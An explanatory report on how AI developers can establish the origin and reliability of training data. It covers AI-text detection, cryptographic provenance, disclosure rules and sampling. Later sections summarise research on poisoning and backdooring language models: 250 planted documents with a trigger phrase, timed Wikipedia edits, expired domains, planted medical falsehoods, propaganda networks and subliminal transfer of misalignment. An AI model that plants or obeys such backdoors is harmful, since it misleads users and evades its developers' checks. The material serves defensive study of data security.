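Detectors can miss far more AI text after it has been through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites the text to disguise it. According to a table in *one pager brief on pangram labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, humanizers cut GPTZero's detection rate from 96 to 35 per cent, Binoculars' from 94 to 30 per cent, and Pangram's from 100 to 73 per cent, though a version of Pangram built to handle humanizers still caught 94 per cent. These figures are for older versions of the detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, also found that Pangram coped well with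 one commercial humanizer while GPTZero and Originality.ai did not. They expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular audits.

Early detectors were especially likely to mistake second-language writing for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays written for an English exam. Pangram has since reported a false-alarm rate of about 0.03 per cent on English learners' writing, though this figure comes from its own tests. Possible bias still affects what developers can conclude about journals. The Peking University team found more suspected AI text in papers from countries where English isn't the main language. Researchers there may use AI more, perhaps for translation, but a biased detector would produce the same pattern.

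Web pages are harder to judge than clean test passages. Visokay and colleagues set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1 per cent of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. The detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI-written text they tested in languages other than English.

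### Filtering ten million articles

Suppose a developer has 10 million newspaper articles, of which AI wrote 9 per cent, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI articles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. The detector misses 45,000 of the 900,000 AI articles and flags 91,000 of the 9.1 million human ones. If the developer discards everything it flags, AI text falls from 9 to about 0.5 per cent of the collection, and about one in ten of the discarded articles is human.

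The result depends heavily on the detector:

| Assumed rates | AI articles left | Human articles discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 45,000 | 91,000 |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.01%, close to the best results on benchmarks | 27,000 | 910 |
| Catches 72%, wrongly flags 4.5%, as Open Pangram might on English web pages | 252,000 | 409,500 |

Raising the detector's threshold would protect more human writing but let more AI writing through. Someone with plenty of articles may not mind losing 91,000 at random, but the detector could mainly discard articles by second-language writers, which would change what the model learns.

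The best detectors are too expensive for a whole web crawl. Desai and colleagues put Pangram's price at $376 per 1,000 documents of average length, so checking the 97 billion documents in Beam's pool would cost about $36 billion. GPT-6.1 Sol, another model they tested, would cost about $2.6 billion. Open Pangram is free to download and processed about 30 pages a second in the study by Visokay and colleagues. At that speed, 1,000 copies could check the pool in about five weeks, but they would make many more mistakes. A whitelist would leave fewer documents to check, and checking 10 million articles with Pangram would cost about $3.8 million.

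### What counts as AI-written

Even a perfect detector would need a definition of AI writing. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say, from its prose. A rule against AI prose would exclude a doctor's paper about her own patients if she wrote it in Portuguese and had a model translate it. The same rule would admit a column whose writer got the argument from a model but wrote the prose himself.

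Text edited by AI is even harder to classify. Some of the "AI prose" in the tests by Desai and colleagues was human writing that a model had edited, and in the lightest edits the model typically changed only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram ignores editing below a certain amount, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts. The same document can count as AI prose under one definition but not the other, and developers can't use a detector to decide which definition to adopt.

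Some evidence suggests that AI authorship is a useful warning about errors. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles labelled AI-written and 100 labelled human, and found false or invented claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Part of this difference may come from the newspapers, since small papers use more AI and may also do less checking. A developer who discarded every article labelled AI-written would also lose the 59 in which the researchers found no such claims.

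AI-written text can also be more trustworthy than most human writing. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He published the formal proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A whitelist that required human authorship would exclude this proof but admit the many earlier failed attempts by humans.

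### Knowing the source and predicting the value

*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, October 2026) tested whether information about a text's source helps a developer choose better training data. Armstrong first trained a classifier to recognise which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7 per cent of the time on the original passages, 53.1 per cent after another model had paraphrased them, and 29 per cent after a model had rewritten them in the style of company filings. Detection of AI text remained almost perfect, though Armstrong tested it against only one collection of human filings.

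Armstrong then had a small model write 160 passages, kept half, retrained the model on those, and repeated the process three times. One rule kept the passages whose source the classifier identified with the least confidence. Another kept those that were most predictable to a separate model. The two rules selected quite different passages, but the model deteriorated at about the same rate under both. Its perplexity on human text rose by 7.4 points a round under the first rule, 7.5 under the second, and 7.4 when Armstrong chose passages at random.

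With five runs of each rule, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points a round or more, so it does not show that the rules are equally good. It also did not test whether replacing AI text with human text helps, as the research on model collapse suggests it can, because all the candidate passages were AI-written. It does show that a classifier can identify sources very accurately and still not help choose useful passages.

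### Traits hidden in harmless text

The identity of the model that wrote a text can matter even if every sentence looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the lists contained no words about animals.

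Harmful traits carried over in the same way. The researchers took number lists from a model that earlier training had made misaligned and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for models trained on numbers from normal models.

The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to Qwen2.5, a model from another company.

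A toy model shows why. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and giving the first model its trait changes them to 0.3 and 0.4. On an unrelated input of 1 and 0.5, its output is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. A second model also starts with both weights at 0. After one small training step towards copying this output, with a learning rate of 0.1, its weights are 0.05 and 0.025. Both have moved towards the first model's weights, even though the input had nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved that when two models start with the same weights, a small enough step towards copying the first model's output never moves the second model's weights against the direction of the original change. In a model with different starting weights, the same change would affect behaviour differently.

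Later work found the effect fragile in some settings. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) traced it to a small number of tokens at which models with different preferences would have produced different output. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapted the idea into a data-poisoning attack that works between different models. The researchers could not filter out the poisoned text even when they knew how it was made.

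Ordinary chatbot text in a newspaper archive is unlikely to pass on traits the way Cloud and colleagues describe. Pretraining normally starts from random weights, which don't match those of any existing chatbot, and the archive mixes text from many writers and models. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of it. Reading that text, or filtering it for harmful content, would not show that it was safe. The developer would also need to know which model wrote it and how that model had behaved.

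The text itself may not reveal which company's model wrote it. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for the other eight developers no model they tested was right more than 35 per cent of the time. Reliable identification would require a record made when the model produced the text.

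## Proving where a document came from

When wording can't reveal who wrote a text, a developer needs a record of its origin. For the drug article dated March 2019, the record would have to show who made the article, when, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether the copy used in training is the one someone reviewed. For example, a curator may approve a page in January, and a crawler may collect different text from the same address in June.

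Cryptographers have good tools for checking single files, but it is much harder to keep evidence of a text's origin attached as the text passes from a publisher to a crawler, a dataset and then a model.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hash a reviewer recorded for an article matches the hash of the developer's copy, the reviewer and the developer have identical copies.

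A hash doesn't show who made a file or when, and if an attacker can replace both an article and its listed hash, the altered article will pass the check. Even harmless changes, such as adding a space, produce a new hash and make a file fail. Extraction software makes such a change to every page in a crawl when it removes the menus.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, an article's hash might be 4, the journal's public key the pair 33 and 3, and its private key 7. The journal raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A reader raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If somebody changes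 the article so that its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the factors of 33, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

The reader also has to know that the key belongs to the journal. Usually a company called a certificate authority checks this and signs a statement confirming it. Even then, anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures.

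A valid signature shows where a document came from, but not whether it is true. If *The Lancet* had signed its 2020 study based on Surgisphere's hospital records, the signature would still be valid today, even though the journal has retracted the paper. A signature from *Wired* on the article by "Margaux Blanchard" would also have been valid, because the magazine did publish it.

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies recommends using hashes to check data in storage and in transit. It also recommends that organisations sign original data, and that whoever revises the data sign each revision, using methods designed to resist quantum computers. Signing is practical for a company's own maintenance records, but most web pages have no signature to check. A secure connection confirms which website is answering the crawler, but the saved page contains no proof of this that the developer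 could later show to an auditor.

### Timestamps, content credentials and manifests

A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The publisher sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together. Like an archived copy, the timestamp gives only the latest date the file could have been created, and it depends on the service being honest. In 1995 a company called Surety began to reduce that dependence by printing a combined hash of its customers' files in the *New York Times*, because nobody could alter every printed copy.

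Timestamps can't help with old text that nobody stamped at the time, but they could protect text collected today against future doubts about its date.

C2PA, a standard from a group of companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, combines several of these tools. Software attaches a signed record, called content credentials, to a picture, video or document. The record can name the program that made the file, list later edits and disclose the use of AI, and a hash ties it to that exact file. Some cameras can sign their pictures this way. A valid credential proves that the signer made these statements about the file, but the statements may be false. Many websites strip credentials when users upload files, so their absence proves very little. Copying a paragraph into a new document also loses the credentials, as does crawling a page and keeping only its words.

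A dataset manifest lists every document in a collection, ideally with its hash, web address, collection date, licence and any later changes. Software makers already use similar lists of components, in formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX, and are extending them to datasets and models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that these formats assume the licence information exists and is reliable.

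Size is not the main obstacle, because SHA-256 hashes for the 97 billion documents in Beam's pool, at 32 bytes each, would take about 3.1 terabytes. A program could also join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash remained, which would take 37 rounds. One timestamp on that final hash would date the entire collection, and anyone with the hash could confirm that a particular document was in the collection by using 37 other hashes, or about 1.2 kilobytes of data.

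A manifest proves what is on the list, but not that the developer trained on everything listed and nothing else.

### Pages that change after review

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily the reviewed copy and the training copy can differ. The researchers studied ten image datasets whose creators distributed lists of web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures later, after some of the websites have closed. Domain names are rented, so when an owner stops paying, somebody else can take over the name and put different content at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the pictures in either of two large datasets. Earlier experiments had found that such a share could be enough to plant specific errors in a model.

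Most developers who train on text download an archive's saved copies of web pages, so changes made after the crawl don't affect them. But a whitelist of website names is still vulnerable to changes in ownership. If a trusted local newspaper closes and its domain expires, the domain's next owner inherits the newspaper's place on the list. Each entry should therefore include the publisher and the period the entry covers, as well as the address.

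Editable sites can be vulnerable even when everyone uses the same copy. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in the snapshot if the article is copied before they undo it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles could have ended up in the snapshots. They made no edits to test this, and Wikipedia's blocks and limits on rapid editing would probably keep the real figure lower. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined.

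Hashes solve the first problem if the dataset's creator records them before anything changes. After the researchers contacted the creators of all ten datasets, six began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets.

A strict hash check can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62 per cent or so, including pictures that websites had changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a picture to fool such a hash.

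The researchers proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when to edit. They estimated that this would protect about 90 per cent of articles from a random malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Both defences work less well for articles that few people watch and for changes subtle enough to look correct.

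Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to correct them. A web page can also change completely for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting content only when it appears on many sites, but an attacker could put malicious content on many sites.

### What audits of real datasets found

Most datasets lack even simple records. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. The sites that hosted them, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, gave no licence for more than 70 per cent. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66 per cent were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

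The researchers then searched papers, code repositories and hosting sites by hand, which reduced the share of datasets with no known licence from 72 to 30 per cent. More than half of the missing licences therefore existed but had become separated from the data. Dates were harder to recover. For each dataset, the researchers used the publication date of the work describing it, which can show that the dataset predates a cutoff but not when its text was written.

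Licences are useful here because they are easy to follow as data moves, although they aren't evidence of reliability and a dataset without one may be accurate. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. In the rest, permissive licences reached the application 95.1 per cent of the time, but every type of licence with stricter conditions did so less than 7 per cent of the time. Wikipedia's text carries two of these stricter types, and only 86 of the 4,849 chains that began with it kept both.

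These figures describe labels, not legal rights, and they come from the best-documented part of the field. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so outsiders have no starting point for tracing the data behind the rest.

A dataset's licence label can be misleading. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, although the books' owners had never agreed to this. A whitelist would favour published books by named authors, and a developer who checked only the label would not have known that these came from a pirate library.

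The origin of a copy can also decide a court case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that judges have considered whether training on a work is lawful separately from whether the developer obtained its copy lawfully. A US court ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The company settled the case for $1.5 billion.

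Poor records can be avoided. In their audit of permissively licensed work, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found both the full licence text and a copyright notice in 74.2 per cent of applications on GitHub, but in only 2.3 per cent of datasets. Dataset publishers mostly lack the long-established habits and tools that programmers have for including these files.

### How records get lost

Records are lost when someone copies a dataset and uploads the data without the accompanying files. Even when datasets had complete notices, only 28 per cent of the models trained on them kept those notices.

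Merging datasets replaces many recorded origins with one. A corpus may list "Common Crawl" as the source of a page, which names the archive but not the publisher. The Data Provenance Initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), lists the licence as "Various" for any collection with more than three different licences and gives the details only in its raw data. A developer who downloaded such a collection without those details couldn't tell which licence applied to which item. Deduplication can also obscure a document's origin. If a journal and a scraper site both carry an article and the software keeps the scraper's copy, the article may lose its connection to the journal.

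A translation doesn't match the original text's hash or signature, because the words have changed. It also has a second author and a second date. A 2025 machine translation of a 2010 article contains old claims in new AI-written prose, so a date filter needs both years.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, distinguishes a document's origin from its lineage, the changes it has gone through since. A developer can preserve both by recording the hash of the original, the hash of the new version and the exact program that turned one into the other. For simple text extraction, an auditor can run the same program on the original and check that the result matches the new version.

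Proving where a document came from is harder when a language model rewrites the text, because the same model and instructions may produce different words each time. The record can still show which document the model received, but not which claims the model added. The survey also raises the question of whether the author is the person who wrote the instructions, the company that built the model, or the people whose work it learned from. Applying a rule that admits only "credible authors" to a corpus with as much AI-written text as K2-Horizon's would require answering that question.

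Training removes the last connection to the source documents, since a model's parameters don't normally show which documents shaped them. Research on tracing a model's data has also developed largely separately from cryptography. The survey left out data security, and its closing list of eleven tools and techniques includes no hashes, signatures or timestamps.

### What disclosure rules let outsiders check

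The European Union, California and China have all issued rules on documenting training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For scraped text, large companies must list the crawlers they used, the collection period and the top 10 per cent of websites by amount of content.

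The owner of a listed site could compare the summary with its own records of crawler visits. The owner of an unlisted site can't tell from the summary whether the developer skipped the site or took too little text to have to name it. This matters because planted documents may well sit on small sites. Developers don't have to disclose individual pages or the exact mix of sources, and they report the total amount of data only in very broad ranges. Regulators can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

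Developers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched extensively and found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major company. The duty to publish had applied to new models since August 2025, but regulators could not enforce it until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market.

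California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used AI-generated data. The law doesn't require a list of websites, so a reader may learn that a company used public web pages without learning which ones.

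China's recommended national standard GB/T 45652-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), is much more detailed. Under the standard, in effect since November 2025, developers should record the web address of each sample from a website, and the names of the dataset and organisation for samples from outside suppliers. For AI-generated text used in fine-tuning, they should record the provider, the model version and the date they obtained the text.

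| Rule | Record of web sources | Who sees it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Names of the largest sites | The public | Whether a large site is listed |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of datasets and their owners | The public | Whether the developer names a dataset |
| China's GB/T 45652-2025 | Web address of each sample | The developer and any assessor | Nothing without the developer's cooperation |

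An assessor under the Chinese standard draws at least 1,000 samples for each type of source and checks that the required details are present. The procedure does not include visiting the address to see whether the text came from there, and the standard doesn't require hashes or signatures that could show whether it did. Each source should also supply at least 1 per cent of the data of its type. That allows at most 100 sources per type, so a "source" can hardly mean a single website in a large crawl.

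The standard also has a different purpose from a reliability whitelist. It limits illegal and harmful content to 5 per cent of a source. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the 2024 draft by Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A developer could use accurate records of origin to remove true documents as easily as false ones.

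Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers above a certain threshold disclose their datasets to an independent evaluator, who could see more than the public does. A developer that also kept a manifest could protect its trade secrets by publishing only the manifest's final hash before training and showing the evaluator the full list in private. If the developer later altered the list, the hash would no longer match. The evaluator would still need to observe the training or repeat it to confirm that the model had learned from those documents and no others.

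## Checking sources by sample, and the planted documents that samples miss

Good records can show where a document came from, but someone still has to decide whether its source is fit to train on. Curators can't read everything in a source, so they read a random sample and judge the rest by it. China has made a version of this procedure a national standard.

### A standard that accepts or rejects whole sources

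The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 together with GB/T 45652-2025, which covers keeping records of training data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the final text. The rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public and mainly target services that could shape public opinion.

Developers have to check each source twice. Before collecting data, they take a random sample from the source. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they must not collect from that source. After collection, they sample the data they downloaded, and if the share is above 5 per cent, they must not train on any of it. The second check can catch pages that changed between review and collection.

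A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Developers have to sample a source before they collect from it, so the standard works like a whitelist, though a lenient one. A site with 10 million pages could have 500,000 bad ones and still qualify. Developers must then filter all the data, and the standard's appendix describes how an assessor can test the result.

| Check | Smallest sample | Needed to pass |
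|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| All text together, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| All text together, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Images, audio and video each get their own checks of the last two kinds. The 4,000 items therefore come from the whole text corpus, not from each source. To check individual sources, the assessor reviews at least a tenth of the developer's own records.

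Not specifying how many pages to sample from each source is a weakness. If 8 per cent of a site's pages break the rules, a developer who samples 100 pages has an 18 per cent chance of finding five or fewer and approving the site. With 1,000 pages, the chance of approving it falls below one in a thousand.

### What the Chinese test measures

The standard lists 29 kinds of content that count against a source. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, pornography, and "false and harmful information". The rest cover discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights.

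Plain inaccuracy isn't among the 29. Content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception" is in a separate group, for services such as medical advice, and does not count towards the 5 per cent. Passing this test is therefore not evidence that a source is reliable. An astrology site could pass even if every prediction on it were wrong, and an accurate archive about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably fail.

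Little is known about enforcement. A catalogue entry classes *GB/T 45654-2025* as "recommended", but companies have a strong reason to follow it. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes its 2024 forerunner as a key reference for companies that want to register a service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, 748 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025. The regulator's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The notice does not mention checks on training data or the number of sources developers have rejected.

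Most publicly visible enforcement concerns what AI systems produce. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that authorities took down nearly a million AI-generated items in three months. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

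### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an assessor reads 4,000 random documents and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a share *p* of the corpus is bad, the chance of this is (1 − *p*) to the power of 4,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.075 per cent, so 0.075 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

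This result is reassuring about the general quality of a corpus, but 0.075 per cent of a billion documents is 750,000. The Chinese pass mark is also much looser than requiring a clean sample. A corpus with 40 million bad documents in a billion would pass the 4,000-item check about half the time.

Sampling is far worse at finding something rare. If somebody has planted 250 documents among a billion, each document the assessor draws has a one-in-four-million chance of being one of them.

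| Documents sampled, all clean | Upper bound on bad documents in a billion | Chance that a sample this size includes any of 250 planted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million | 0.025% |
| 4,000 | 750,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 2.5% |
| 12 million | 250 | 95% |

Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would keep 100 people busy for a year. They would come across about three of the 250 planted documents, and would still have to recognise them.

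Sampling each source separately helps when the planted documents are all on one site. On a site with 10,000 pages, 250 planted ones make up 2.5 per cent, and a sample of 200 pages would almost certainly include some. The site would still pass under the Chinese rule, because 2.5 per cent is below the limit. If the 250 documents were spread across 250 sites of that size, one on each, sampling 200 pages from every site would turn up about five of them.

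### Why 250 documents matter

The number 250 comes from the largest experiment so far on data poisoning. Data poisoning means placing text where developers will train on it, in order to change what a model does. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the experiment to find out how much text an attacker would need. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

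Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

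They then had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant the text had clearly broken down. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any size.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

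The tested effect was narrow, however. The models learned to write gibberish after a rare phrase, which is a nuisance, but teaching them to give subtly false answers could take more documents. Anthropic notes that earlier work found more harmful behaviours harder to plant, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German weakened slowly as the model trained on clean text.

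Anthropic adds that the attackers' main difficulty was always getting their text into the corpus at all, rather than the number of documents. A whitelist makes this step harder.

### Whether the effects last

Results conflict on whether later training removes harmful behaviour planted in pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that such behaviour survived clean later training, more strongly in their 4-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones.

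Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions with no trigger, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, a dose of 0.001 per cent raised this from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent. That dose was about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. Instruction tuning on clean examples removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned model at 53.6 per cent and an unpoisoned one at 51.3. Larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

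One explanation is that ordinary later training includes plenty of text in which a model has to compare two products, but almost none that contains a rare trigger. Neither study tested this, and both used models far smaller than current ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found larger ones more susceptible, but it studied fine-tuning, where developers can choose their data much more carefully.

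### False medical text

For a whitelist meant to improve reliability, a more direct worry is a model that repeats a falsehood in an ordinary answer. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found that replacing 0.001 per cent of a training corpus's tokens with articles that gave harmful medical advice was enough to make a model more likely to produce harmful statements. In the 105-billion-token corpus they used for their larger models, that share would be about 1,700 articles of the length they wrote. If the other documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a sample of 4,000 documents would have about a 6 per cent chance of including one of these articles.

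Standard benchmarks, including medical exam questions, did not reveal the problem either, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean ones. A developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to recheck the data.

The researchers also rated the sources in the Pile, a public training collection, by how easily an outsider could add false text to them. They called 15 of its 22 parts "stable", including medical papers, court opinions and patents, and the other seven "vulnerable", including Common Crawl, GitHub and video subtitles. Most of the Pile's mentions of medical terms came from the medical papers, so a whitelist of stable sources would keep most of its medical text, but it would lose a significant amount from Common Crawl.

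A source that Alber and colleagues classed as "stable" can still be inaccurate. They put Project Gutenberg's old books in this group because nobody can now corrupt a book from before 1919, but they accepted that its medicine may be out of date. They also counted peer-reviewed papers as stable, although paper mills have placed thousands of articles in journals. They listed Wikipedia as stable too, despite the risk of vandalism.

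### Propaganda in a public archive

These experiments show what planted text could do, but there is less evidence about what planted text has entered training data. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab believes the network almost certainly aims to influence language models.

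DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl published in April 2026, counted about 40,000 archived pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion pages. Even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, a sample of 4,000 pages would have an 8 per cent chance of including any of them. A search for the site's name would find them immediately.

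The lab then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original words. The lab used the version without assistant training, which is more likely to reveal memorised text.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| An article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
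| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match |
| News sites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages without their text | No match |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, which Glassbridge sites circulated | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| The Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages | Not tested |

The lab could not test Llama on the Pravda network because Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before most of the network's pages existed. The audit therefore shows that Pravda's text is available to developers, but not that a model has learned it.

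The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained on the article, though possibly on a copy from another site. The press release also appeared on PR Newswire, so Llama may have learned it there. Llama's failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret, because Meta may have filtered it out or Llama may have trained on it without memorising it. A model can memorise one page repeated 17 times more readily than ten thousand different pages.

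A model that can recite the biolabs article from its first sentence could still call the story false when a user asks about it. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models' answers "almost certainly", which is a stronger claim than its tests support. It also argues that a poisoned model can only be fixed by training it again from the beginning, but the studies in which clean training weakened planted effects suggest that this isn't always true.

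Studies of chatbots disagree about how much influence the network has. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. NewsGuard built its questions, some of them leading, around claims the network had spread. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that about 5 per cent of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. Those references appeared mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered, so the researchers blamed a lack of good information more than deliberate manipulation.

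Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so neither study can separate what a model learned in training from what it had just looked up. A developer can block a site from search results in a day, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. That is a reason to exclude known propaganda sites from training data even while their effect is uncertain.

### Texts written for future models

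Some people who post text for models to learn from have no political aim. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes users who formed intense attachments to chatbot personas, often with mystical themes. They published manifestos and prompts that their chatbots had helped write, and some hoped that future models would train on these texts and take on the same persona.

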